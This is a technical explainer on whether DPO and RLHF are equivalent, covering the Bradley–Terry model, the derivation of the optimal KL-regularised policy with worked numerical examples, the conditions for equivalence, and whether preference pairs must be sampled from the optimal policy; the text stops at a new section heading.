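# Are DPO and RLHF equivalent? Preference data, the optimal policy and statistical rejection sampling

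## What are RLHF and DPO, and what would it mean for them to be equivalent?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are two methods for training a language model on human judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers apply them late in training, once a model can predict text well but does not yet answer questions the way people want. RLHF is the older method and became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO a few months later in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It replaces most of the RLHF procedure with a single loss function of the kind used to train ordinary classifiers. Some writers count DPO as a form of RLHF, but Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, reserve the name RLHF for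 the procedure with a separate reward model and a reinforcement-learning stage. Comparing the two methods requires that narrower definition.

RLHF and DPO both treat a language model as a probability distribution over responses. Given a prompt x, the model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y, and it answers by sampling one response from this distribution. The literature on both methods calls the distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

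### The three stages of RLHF

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect good answers to many prompts and train the model to reproduce them. Later stages start from the resulting SFT model, and a frozen copy of it usually serves as the reference policy, π_ref, which the final model should stay fairly close to.

In the second stage, the developers give the SFT model a prompt, draw two responses, and ask a person which is better. Each judgement yields a preference pair, written (x, y_w, y_l), where x is the prompt, y_w is the winning response and y_l is the losing one. Comparisons are useful because people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an excellent one.

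Turning comparisons into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians proposed in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden true reward r*(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

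The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. So even when one response is better, some labels will favor the other. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO depends on this fact.

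The developers then train a reward model r_φ, typically a language model whose last layer outputs one number instead of a distribution over words. The letter φ stands for its adjustable parameters. They fit it by maximum likelihood, that is, they look for the φ under which the labels that people actually gave are as probable as possible. This amounts to minimising

L(φ) = −E[ log σ( r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l) ) ]

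where E is the average over the pairs in the dataset. A reward model that scores the winner 2 points above the loser pays a loss of about 0.13 on that pair. If it has the two the wrong way round by the same margin, it pays about 2.13.

The third stage uses reinforcement learning to find a policy π that scores well on the reward model while staying near the reference. It maximises

E[ r_φ(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

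with the responses y drawn from π itself. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π puts weight on responses that are improbable under π_ref. It is not symmetric, so swapping the two policies generally changes its value. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and a policy trained to maximize reward without a penalty tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The number β controls how strongly departures from the reference are penalized. When β is near zero, the best policy puts nearly all its probability on the highest-reward response, and when β is very large, it stays close to π_ref.

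The optimal policy, π*, is the policy that maximises this objective when the true reward r* replaces r_φ. Nobody has access to r*, so RLHF can only try to reach π* using the reward model. It may fail because the reward model is wrong or because the reinforcement learning stops short of the maximum. The reinforcement learning stage is also difficult in practice, because a response is a sequence of discrete words drawn at random and the objective can't be differentiated directly. The standard solution is an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which generates new responses throughout training.

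### The DPO loss

DPO keeps the SFT model and the preference pairs and drops the rest. It adjusts the parameters θ of the policy so as to minimise

L_DPO(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

The first fraction in the formula compares the probability of the winning response under the model in training with its probability under the reference model, and its logarithm is positive if training has made the winner more likely. The second fraction does the same for the losing response. The DPO loss subtracts the second logarithm from the first and multiplies the result by β. This quantity replaces the difference in rewards in the reward-model loss, while the σ, the outer logarithm and the average stay the same. DPO therefore trains a reward model whose score for a response is β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), and this "implicit reward" is computed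 directly from the language model's own probabilities.

At the start of training π_θ equals π_ref, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is log 2, or about 0.693. If β = 0.1 and training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the number inside σ rises to about 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.626. Pairs that the implicit reward puts in the wrong order get the largest updates. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it can also fall while both probabilities go down, as long as the loser's falls by a larger factor. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, describes this as common.

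DPO does not require the model to generate anything during training. Rafailov and colleagues nonetheless claim that it "implicitly optimizes the same objective as existing RLHF algorithms". They justify this by taking the known formula for the best policy under any given reward, rearranging it to express the reward in terms of the policy, and substituting that expression into the Bradley–Terry model.

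### Where the compared responses come from

In the standard version of both RLHF and DPO, the SFT model generates both responses in each pair. Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO this way, but add that in practice people would rather reuse public datasets than gather new human judgements. If the model that generated a public dataset's responses isn't available, they train a substitute reference model on the preferred responses, to reduce the mismatch between the policy that wrote the responses and the π_ref in the loss.

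Public preference datasets often mix outputs from several models. One well-known dataset has about 93,000 human comparisons between model-written summaries of Reddit posts. A mixture can include outputs from the SFT model, earlier or current versions of a model already trained with RLHF, and systems from other developers, often in unknown proportions.

The more recent datasets that Lambert describes depart further from the original recipe, and many contain no human labels. In UltraFeedback, a strong model rated the outputs of other models. For Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, the larger pool of responses included some from the model being trained. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both from 2025, the preferred response in each pair came from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion. Pairs like these are hard to see as draws from the SFT model,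 and they are certainly not draws from π*.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) later argued that this matters in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced statistical rejection sampling optimisation (RSO). They hold that a maximum-likelihood estimate of the optimal policy requires preference pairs sampled from that policy, whereas DPO uses pairs from other policies. They think even human-labelled pairs from the SFT model are unsuitable, and propose using a reward model to help generate pairs that approximate samples from the optimal policy.

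The choice of pairs can matter in at least one uncontroversial way. When a model cannot fit all the comparisons at once, it has to compromise, giving more weight to the frequent ones. A proposition in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) expresses the DPO solution as exactly this kind of frequency-weighted compromise. The claim of Liu and colleagues is much broader.

### Four meanings of "equivalent"

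Two training methods can be equivalent in at least four ways, and evidence for one of them may be worth nothing for another.

RLHF and DPO may have the same optimum with unlimited data. Shi and colleagues assume an endless supply of labelled pairs, with responses drawn from the reference policy, and optimisers that always find the best available policy. They prove that both methods then reach the highest attainable value of expected true reward minus β times the KL divergence, provided that the family of reward models contains the true reward and the family of policies contains π*. If either condition fails, the two methods can give different results, and which does better depends on where the models fall short. Such failures are common. Shi and colleagues point out that OpenAI's InstructGPT work paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion.

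RLHF and DPO could also be equivalent in the sense that they return the same solution from the same finite dataset, whether or not that solution is correct. The comparison is between a policy optimised exactly against a reward model fitted to a set of labelled pairs and the policy DPO learns from the same pairs. A lemma in *RLHF and IIA* (2023) establishes that the two policies are identical whenever some reward function minimises the reward-model loss. The proof uses the fact that each reward function's loss equals the DPO loss of its optimal policy. If some policy had a lower DPO loss than the one RLHF returns, its implicit reward would have a lower reward-model loss than the minimum, which is a contradiction. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, reach a similar result for reward models and policies of matching flexibility, as long as the policy family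 contains the solution. The equivalence holds for any number of pairs, however poorly they cover the possible responses, so both methods can return the same bad policy.

In the strictest sense, RLHF and DPO would be equivalent if they gave the same loss for every policy, including suboptimal ones. They are not equivalent in this sense. Maximising the RLHF objective amounts to minimising the reverse KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π*), while *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024) links the DPO objective to the forward divergence, KL(π* ‖ π). *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a simplified case, with two responses per prompt, a uniform reference and β = 1, in which the losses differ only in the direction of the divergence.

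A numerical example in that setting shows how the direction of the divergence matters. Suppose π* gives the two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a uniform policy gives them 0.5 and 0.5, and an overconfident policy gives them 0.999 and 0.001. The forward divergence from π* is about 0.37 for both policies, but the reverse divergence is 0.51 for the uniform policy and 0.10 for the overconfident one. Both divergences are zero at π*, so a model that can reach π* ends up with the same policy under either. If a model could reach only the other two policies, RLHF would clearly favor the overconfident one, while DPO would rank them nearly equally.

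Most practitioners care instead about whether the trained models are equally good. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as PPO-based RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Most later comparisons have favoured RLHF. Swamy and colleagues cite academic, industrial and open-source studies in which two-stage methods that sample from the model during training beat purely offline ones, and they find this puzzling because their own theorems predict no difference. Lambert puts DPO "a hair behind" but adds that developers of leading models still use it widely, because it is simple and because the choice of data usually matters more than the choice of algorithm. It is hard to treat these experiments as tests of the mathematics, because a typical comparison changes the loss, the optimiser and the source of the responses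 all at once.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing these meanings. Taken literally, the claim that DPO and RLHF have "the same objective" is about the loss for every policy, and it is false, but the derivation behind it is about the optimum. PPO can beat DPO on a benchmark even though the theorem holds for unlimited data, and the DPO run need not have been badly tuned. Liu and colleagues' objection is about estimating π*, so testing it means checking whether the source of the pairs changes the policy DPO reaches, first with unlimited data and then with a finite dataset.

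Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO optimises the same objective as RLHF only if, for every pair in the data, the optimal policy gives the human-preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition can fail. Suppose the reference policy makes the worse response 100 times as likely as the better one, the better one has a true reward 1 point higher, and β is 0.5. The optimal policy shifts the odds by a factor of e^(1/0.5), or about 7.4, which still leaves the worse response about 13.5 times as likely. Yang and colleagues conclude that the two methods then pursue fundamentally different objectives. But the DPO loss on that pair, averaged over unlimited labels, is lowest when the implicit reward difference is also 1 point, which happens at the same odds of 13.5 to 1. The two methods therefore share an optimum,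 though the example calls into question whether π* was a good target when the reference was so poor. Yang and colleagues grant that RLHF also favours the worse response here and defend this as the optimal trade-off between reward and the KL penalty, but the same defence applies to the policy that minimises DPO's loss.

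## How does DPO's derivation reach the RLHF solution, and on what conditions?

The derivation starts from a formula for the policy that maximises the RLHF objective. The formula is exact for any reward function if the choice of policy is unrestricted.

### The optimal policy for a given reward

Take a single prompt x and any reward function r. The expected reward is an average over responses drawn from π, and so is the KL divergence from π_ref, which means the whole objective is one average:

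J(π) = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ], with y drawn from π

Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β E[ log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ) ]

The inner denominator multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward. These products don't add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their total, Z(x), gives a proper distribution:

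π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Statisticians call Z(x) the partition function. Written in terms of π_r, the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π_r )

Z(x) does not depend on π, so the best policy is the one with the smallest KL divergence from π_r. Rafailov and colleagues then use Gibbs' inequality to show that this divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the policy is π_r itself. Any other policy scores lower by exactly β times its KL divergence from π_r. If r is the true reward r*, then π_r is the optimal policy π*.

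An example with three possible responses, A, B and C, and β = 1 shows the formula at work.

| Response | π_ref | True reward | π_ref · exp(reward) | π* | log(π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 2.793, and dividing each entry by Z gives π*. C goes from the least likely response to the most likely. B has a higher reward than A but becomes slightly less likely, because a response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z, which is 1.027 here.

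The optimal policy has an average reward of 1.350 and a KL penalty of 0.323, for a score of 1.027. The reference policy, without further training, scores 0.7. A policy that always answers C gets the full reward of 2 but incurs a penalty of log 5, or 1.609, so it scores 0.391, which is lower than the reference policy.

### Removing the reward and the partition function

The formula for π_r is hard to use directly on a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Even estimating it is expensive. Rafailov and colleagues instead take logarithms and solve for the reward:

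r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

This holds for any reward, including the true one. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( β log( π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) )

In the last column of the table, the value for B exceeds the value for A by 1, so the formula predicts that people prefer B to A with probability σ(1) = 0.731. The value for C exceeds the value for B by 1, which also gives 0.731, and the value for A by 2, which gives 0.881. The true rewards give the same three probabilities, although every number in the column is 1.027 below the corresponding reward.

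π* is unknown, but people's labels are evidence about the left-hand side of this equation. DPO replaces π* with the trainable policy π_θ and fits θ to maximise the probability of the observed labels. This is equivalent to minimising the DPO loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the labels' probabilities.

The same substitution works when people rank several responses instead of comparing two. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining response, and Z(x) cancels within each choice.

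### Can a policy represent any reward?

The probabilities in π have to sum to 1, so β log(π/π_ref) cannot be just any function, and the substitution might seem to limit the rewards that DPO can learn. The rewards 0, 1 and 2 in the example do not have this form, because multiplying the reference probabilities by the exponentials of these rewards gives a total of 2.793 instead of 1.

Theorem 1 of the DPO paper addresses this concern. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards give the same Bradley–Terry probabilities. They also have the same optimal policy, since adding f(x) to every reward multiplies both the numerator of π_r and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β). If β is positive and π_ref gives every response a positive probability, as the theorem assumes, then every class of equivalent rewards contains a member of the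 form β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π.

The proof follows in one line from the formula for the reward. Subtracting β log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt, from any reward r leaves β log(π_r/π_ref). In the example, this turns the rewards 0, 1 and 2 into −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that each class has only one such member. If there were two, their policies π and π′ would satisfy π′ = π · exp(f(x)/β) for some f. Both policies sum to 1, so the factor must be 1 and the policies are the same. Conversely, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) shows in a lemma that any policy that gives no probability to responses that π_ref rules out is the optimal policy for its own implicit reward. Policies and classes of rewards therefore match one to one, so training a policy directly loses nothing that a separate reward function could have expressed.

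The theorem guarantees only that some distribution π corresponds to the true reward. A particular neural network may be unable to represent that distribution, and even if it can, training may not find it.

### Why π* minimises the loss

Consider one pair of responses, and suppose that people prefer the first with probability p while the policy's implicit rewards predict q. Averaged over many labels, the loss on this pair is

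−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

This is the cross-entropy between the true and predicted probabilities. It equals the entropy of p, which no policy can change, plus the KL divergence between p and q, which is zero only when q = p. For the comparison of B with A, where p is 0.731, the correct prediction gives a loss of 0.582. Predicting 0.5, which favors neither response, gives 0.693, and the overconfident prediction of 0.9 gives slightly more, 0.696.

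The size of the updates explains why the loss settles at the true probability. Each label pushes the policy toward the response that won, with a force proportional to the probability the policy gave to the opposite outcome. When q is 0.731, 73.1% of the labels push toward B with a force of 0.269, and 26.9% push toward A with a force of 0.731. Both products are 0.197, so on average the policy stays where it is. The labels that favor the worse response stop DPO from pushing the two responses ever further apart.

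*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version. Among all functions that score a pair of responses, one minimises the population loss if and only if its predicted log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), equal the true log-odds on essentially every pair the data can contain.

The optimal policy predicts the true probability on every pair, as shown earlier with the Bradley–Terry formula. It therefore reaches the lowest possible loss on each pair, and on any average over pairs, however common each one is. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* describes a compromise between pairs weighted by their frequency, but no compromise is needed here because the predictions are exact on every pair. If the three pairs in the example are equally common, the loss starts at 0.693 and reaches its minimum of 0.510 at π*. The minimum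 is above zero because people's labels are noisy.

### The conditions

Reaching π* by minimising the DPO loss, and reaching the same policy through RLHF, depends on seven conditions:

- People's labels follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The reference policy gives every response a positive probability.
- The comparisons link all the responses to a prompt.
- The policy is realisable, meaning that some setting of the model's parameters produces π* exactly.
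- The data are unlimited, so the loss is an average over the true preference probabilities.
- Optimisation is exact.
- DPO and RLHF use the same β.

RLHF also needs a family of reward models that contains the true reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

#### Bradley–Terry labels

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a preference between two responses equal the difference between their rewards. For any three responses A, B and C, the differences from A to B, B to C and C back to A must therefore sum to zero. Wills and colleagues prove that a reward function that explains the preferences exists if and only if the log-odds sum to zero in this way for essentially every such triple.

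People can fail the test without being irrational. Suppose they prefer B to A and C to B 73.1% of the time, as before, but prefer C to A only 75% of the time. The ordering is consistent, but no three rewards reproduce these percentages, because any rewards that fit the first two make the third 88.1%.

DPO and RLHF share this condition. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues argue that RLHF rests on two approximations. The first is that a score for each response can replace preferences between pairs. The second is that a reward model fitted to the collected data will also be accurate on new responses generated by the policy. They describe DPO as avoiding the second approximation, but it still relies on the first.

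Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also propose a family of objectives that don't include a reward. Each maximizes the average of an increasing function Ψ of the probability that the policy's response beats one from a fixed opponent, minus the usual KL penalty. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that if Ψ is the log-odds, the optimum is the same as DPO's, but only under Bradley–Terry. Under that model, the log-odds equal the reward of the policy's response minus the reward of the opponent's. Averaging over the opponent's responses therefore subtracts an amount that depends only on the prompt, which doesn't change the optimal policy. Without Bradley–Terry, the log-odds can't be written as this difference in rewards.

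#### Positive probabilities and finite rewards

If π_ref gives a response zero probability, the formula for π* gives it zero too, however high its reward, and the ratio in the DPO loss is undefined. A language model normally gives every sequence of words nonzero probability, so in theory the condition that π_ref be nonzero holds. In practice, the probability of a good response may be so small that no dataset of realistic size would include it.

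The rewards must also be finite, which rules out pairs in which one response is always preferred. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) therefore assumes that every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1.

One of the DPO paper's experiments breaks this condition. To measure how well DPO optimises the RLHF objective, Rafailov and colleagues trained models to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier in place of human judges. In each pair, the continuation with the higher positive score won. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the other one would sometimes have won, especially when the scores were close. DPO did very well in this experiment, but the derivation does not explain why, because with unlimited data of this kind no finite reward minimises the loss.

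#### Comparisons that link the responses

The DPO loss determines π* only if people's comparisons link every pair of responses to a prompt, either directly or through a chain of other responses.

Suppose that people compare A with B but never see C. The loss is lowest whenever B is 1.63 times as likely as A, whatever C's probability. For A, B and C, the probabilities (0.361, 0.589, 0.050) and (0.038, 0.062, 0.900) therefore fit the labels as well as π* does. Training a separate reward model would not help, because the labels contain no information about C's reward. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) makes the same point for ranking in general: if two groups are never compared with each other, doubling the strength of everyone in one group leaves the likelihood unchanged.

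People don't need to compare every pair directly. If they compare A with B and B with C, the gap between A and C follows. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, these gaps determine their values.

#### Realisability and exact optimisation

The derivation of π_r assumes that π can be any distribution. Shi and colleagues describe the original DPO analysis as tabular, meaning that the model has a separate parameter for each pair of prompt and response. A neural network shares its parameters across all prompts and responses, so changing the probability of one response changes others, and the network may be unable to represent π*.

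For some purposes, it matters less if training stops short of the minimum loss. Wills and colleagues measure how often a policy, compared with the reference, raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. If the population loss is within ε of its lowest possible value, this accuracy is within √(2ε) of the best possible. The guarantee is loose, since a loss 0.01 above the minimum still allows accuracy to fall short by 14 percentage points. They also warn that high accuracy does not establish that the model's responses are good.

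For RLHF, exact optimisation means that the reinforcement learning stage finds the maximum, and the film-review experiment suggests that PPO did not. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO at equal KL divergence from the reference policy, and DPO earned more reward at every divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward (the classifier's score). At any given KL divergence, no policy can earn more true reward than the optimal policy for the β that produces that divergence, so PPO would at least have tied with DPO if it had optimised the true reward exactly. The result is good evidence that DPO is easier to optimise, but it cannot show that DPO aims at a better solution.

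#### The same β

If DPO and RLHF use different values of β, they have different optimal policies even when every other condition holds. In the three-response example, halving β to 0.5 changes π* from (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) to (0.037, 0.163, 0.801).

DPO and RLHF can be hard to match because developers sometimes give RLHF a limit on the KL divergence instead of a penalty. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) state in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the two versions of RLHF are equivalent, in that every limit corresponds to some penalty weight β. In the example, a limit of 0.323 corresponds to β = 1 and a limit of 0.915 to β = 0.5. But the right β depends on the rewards, so developers cannot know it in advance. Rafailov and colleagues avoided this problem in the film-review experiment by training DPO with four values of β and PPO with four KL targets, then comparing the resulting curves of reward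 against KL divergence.

Yang and colleagues also require that π* itself favour the preferred response, but they concede in an appendix that the substitution into the Bradley–Terry formula works without this condition. Their proof that the condition is necessary counts only labels in which the better response won. Because the proof omits the opposite labels, the same calculation would show that π* fails to minimise the DPO loss even on pairs that satisfy the condition.

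### What survives with a finite dataset

With a limited number of labels, the observed win rates differ from the true probabilities by chance, so neither method reliably returns π*. The two methods can still agree, as the lemma in *RLHF and IIA* established.

Gölz and colleagues prove this by direct substitution, in a setting where people disagree. Each person has their own utilities for the possible responses and makes noisy comparisons based on them, so no single reward function need explain the pooled labels. RLHF nonetheless fits one reward function to all the labels by maximum likelihood. Gölz and colleagues then take the DPO loss on the same dataset and replace β log(π/π_ref) with a reward r̂ wherever it appears. The result is the reward-model loss, term by term. If r_ML is the reward function that minimises it, the DPO policy is

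π_DPO(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r_ML(x, y)/β)

where ∝ means "equal after dividing by the total". RLHF applies the formula for the optimal policy to the same r_ML and gets the same answer, provided that it uses the same β and optimises exactly. Theorem 1 closes a small gap in the argument by ensuring that r_ML, after a shift that changes no preference, really does have the form β log(π/π_ref).

The argument requires an unrestricted policy, so that it can match the optimal policy for r_ML. It does not depend on how the labels were produced, so DPO and RLHF would agree even if people had chosen their labels by tossing coins.

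The shared policy can be poor even when labels are plentiful. Suppose 60% of people gain 2 units of utility from response X compared with response Y, while the other 40% lose 4. On average, people are 0.4 units worse off with X. The majority pick X with probability 0.881 and the minority with probability 0.018, so X wins 53.6% of comparisons. Starting from a reference policy that treats the two responses equally, with β = 1, both DPO and RLHF would learn to answer X 53.6% of the time as the dataset grew. The policy that maximises average utility minus the KL penalty would answer X only 40.1% of the time. Gölz and colleagues make the general point that both methods fail to reach this policy because the fitted reward is not the average utility.

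The equality also assumes that a finite r_ML exists. If C wins all its comparisons, raising C's reward always makes the labels more probable, so no finite estimate maximizes their likelihood. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives the exact condition, which Ford proved in 1957. If we draw an arrow from each response to every response it has beaten at least once, a unique finite estimate, up to a constant shift, exists if and only if a path of arrows leads from every response to every other. The estimate is therefore still finite when C always beats A, as long as A has beaten B at least once and B has beaten C at least once.

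*Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) shows that, when the comparisons link all the items, the probability that this condition holds approaches 1 as the number of labels per pair grows. With few labels, the condition usually fails. If people label each of the three pairs in the example only once, a finite estimate exists only when the three labels form a cycle, which has a probability of about 13%.

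### What the DPO paper assumes about its data

An estimator is consistent if it converges on the right answer as the data grow. Rafailov and colleagues claim consistency for DPO only "under suitable assumption of the preference data distribution", and they cite Bong and Rinaldo's *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) for the details. The assumptions in that paper concern which items people compare, how often, and how far apart the items are in quality.

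Later work requires fairly few comparisons. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) covers random designs in which each pair of n items has some chance of being compared. The estimates converge for all items at once if the smallest such chance exceeds log n / n by a logarithmic factor. Ignoring constants, that means comparing each of 1,000 items with a few dozen others instead of all 999.

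These ranking theorems apply to a fixed list of items, each compared many times. A prompt has far too many possible responses for that, and most never appear in any dataset. A language model therefore has to generalise from similar prompts and responses, which the theorems do not cover.

Drawing both responses from π_ref, as the DPO paper recommends, meets the linking condition in the idealised setting if π_ref gives every response a positive probability, because with unlimited data every pair eventually appears. Two of the paper's three experiments instead reused existing datasets. The summarisation labels came from earlier work that had sampled responses from a different SFT model with similar training. The dialogue data contained 170,000 conversations with an assistant whose underlying model Rafailov and colleagues could not identify. The derivation does not guarantee that responses from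 another model link everything π* might produce, since that depends on the model used.

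## Must the preference pairs be drawn from the optimal policy?

Liu and colleagues object on statistical grounds to training DPO on pairs from any source other than π*.

### The argument for sampling from π*

Liu and colleagues start from the same equation as DPO, which expresses the probability of a preference in terms of π* and the reference policy. The unknown, π*, is a probability distribution over responses, so they call finding it a "density estimation problem".

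Density estimation often starts with samples from an unknown distribution and finds the model that makes those samples most probable. To estimate the distribution of heights in Norway, a statistician has to measure Norwegians. A sample of Spaniards would give the distribution for Spain, no matter how large the sample was. By the same reasoning, someone who wants to estimate π* should collect responses from π*.

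Even human-labelled pairs from the SFT model do not meet this standard. Liu and colleagues write that using them is "still not strictly MLE" (maximum likelihood estimation), because the sampling distribution does not match π*. They also criticise the DPO paper for not studying the effect of sampling.

In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu et al. use a substitute for the optimal policy π*, namely the policy that would be optimal if a fitted reward model were correct. They expect the distribution of its responses to be closer to π* than that of the SFT model's responses or of the responses in existing human comparisons.

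Liu and colleagues write in their abstract that maximum likelihood requires pairs from the optimal policy, but in the section on estimation they call such pairs desirable. The stronger version is the one that spread. They kept it in the abstract when the paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024, and *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) cites it as an established fact.

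Testing whether DPO requires preference pairs from π* is different from testing whether it only works better with them. If DPO requires them, training it on other pairs should lead to the wrong policy even with unlimited labels. If it only works better with them, it should find π* from either source but need fewer labels when the pairs come from π*.

### What the likelihood contains

To test the requirement, it helps to write out the probability of a whole labelled example. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) does this for two responses drawn independently from one policy. With a general pair distribution q in place of that policy, the formula is

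P(x, y₁, y₂, label) = ρ(x) · q(y₁, y₂|x) · P(label | x, y₁, y₂)

where ρ is the distribution of prompts. DPO models only the last factor. Taking logarithms and adding up over the dataset gives

log-likelihood(θ) = Σ log ρ(x) + Σ log q(y₁, y₂|x) + Σ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

The first two sums do not contain θ, so they change every policy's log-likelihood by the same amount and do not affect which policy has the highest. The remaining sum is the negative of the DPO loss times the number of pairs. Minimising the DPO loss is therefore maximum likelihood for any fixed q, including the SFT model or an unknown mixture of models. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, describe DPO as maximum likelihood in this way before they ask which pairs developers should choose.

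With β = 1 and unlimited labels, π* is the policy that minimises the loss in the three-response example, whether the pairs come from π_ref, which favours A, or from π*, which favours C. The minimum loss, averaged over pairs of different responses, is 0.512 for pairs from π_ref and 0.514 for pairs from π*. The two values differ because the sources mix easy and hard comparisons in different proportions.

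Liu and colleagues observe that the preference equation does not depend on how the two responses were drawn. They correctly infer that developers have to decide where to get their pairs. But the observation also undermines the requirement that the pairs come from the optimal policy, since any source that links all the responses will lead DPO to π* if the derivation's other conditions hold.

A result in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) also supports this. For a fixed list of responses, DPO has exactly one optimum under any sampling distribution that gives every response a positive probability. The result does not assume Bradley–Terry preferences, and without them the optimum can change with the sampling distribution. If preferences do follow Bradley–Terry, π* minimises the loss on every pair, so π* must be the single optimum under every such distribution.

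In DPO the data are the labels, and the responses only determine which questions people answer. The comparison with measuring heights fails because the heights are themselves the data. A trial of how a drug's dose affects recovery is a closer comparison. The researchers choose the doses, and they can learn the dose–response curve without matching the doses that doctors will later prescribe.

If the responses came from π*, nobody would need the labels, because a developer could train a model to reproduce the responses, as in supervised fine-tuning. In the example, 1,000 pairs from π* would contain about 1,058 copies of C and 584 of B. Estimating log(π*(C)/π*(B)) from these counts would give a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 0.05. Estimating it from the labels on direct comparisons of B with C in the same dataset would give a standard error of about 0.13.

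The DPO loss does not use those counts, so it is not the full likelihood when the pairs come from the exact π*, because q then depends on the policy that DPO is estimating. This problem does not arise for the pairs that Liu and colleagues generate, since these come from a fixed estimate of π*. How often a response appears in those pairs reflects the reward model and adds no new evidence about people's preferences.

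*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) describes DPO as estimating likelihood ratios, which is a better description than density estimation. A likelihood ratio here is the policy's probability of one response divided by its probability of another. At DPO's optimum, the reference policy and the preference data determine these ratios, and the ratios determine the whole policy. Any dataset that compares two responses provides evidence about their ratio, no matter where the responses came from.

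The factorisation assumes that the label depends only on the prompt and the two responses, and some recent datasets violate this. In the Olmo 3 data, a label records only which response came from the larger of two models. If each model wrote its response independently, DPO's best implicit reward is log(π_large/π_small), up to a constant for each prompt, and the policy it learns is proportional to π_ref · (π_large/π_small)^(1/β).

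*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) includes a theorem of this kind, which shows that DPO changes the reference policy according to the ratio between the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. The paper warns that DPO and RLHF may then converge to very different policies. But a reward model fitted to the same labels would learn the same ratio, so RLHF would avoid this problem only if its reward model were trained on different data.

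### Regression under covariate shift

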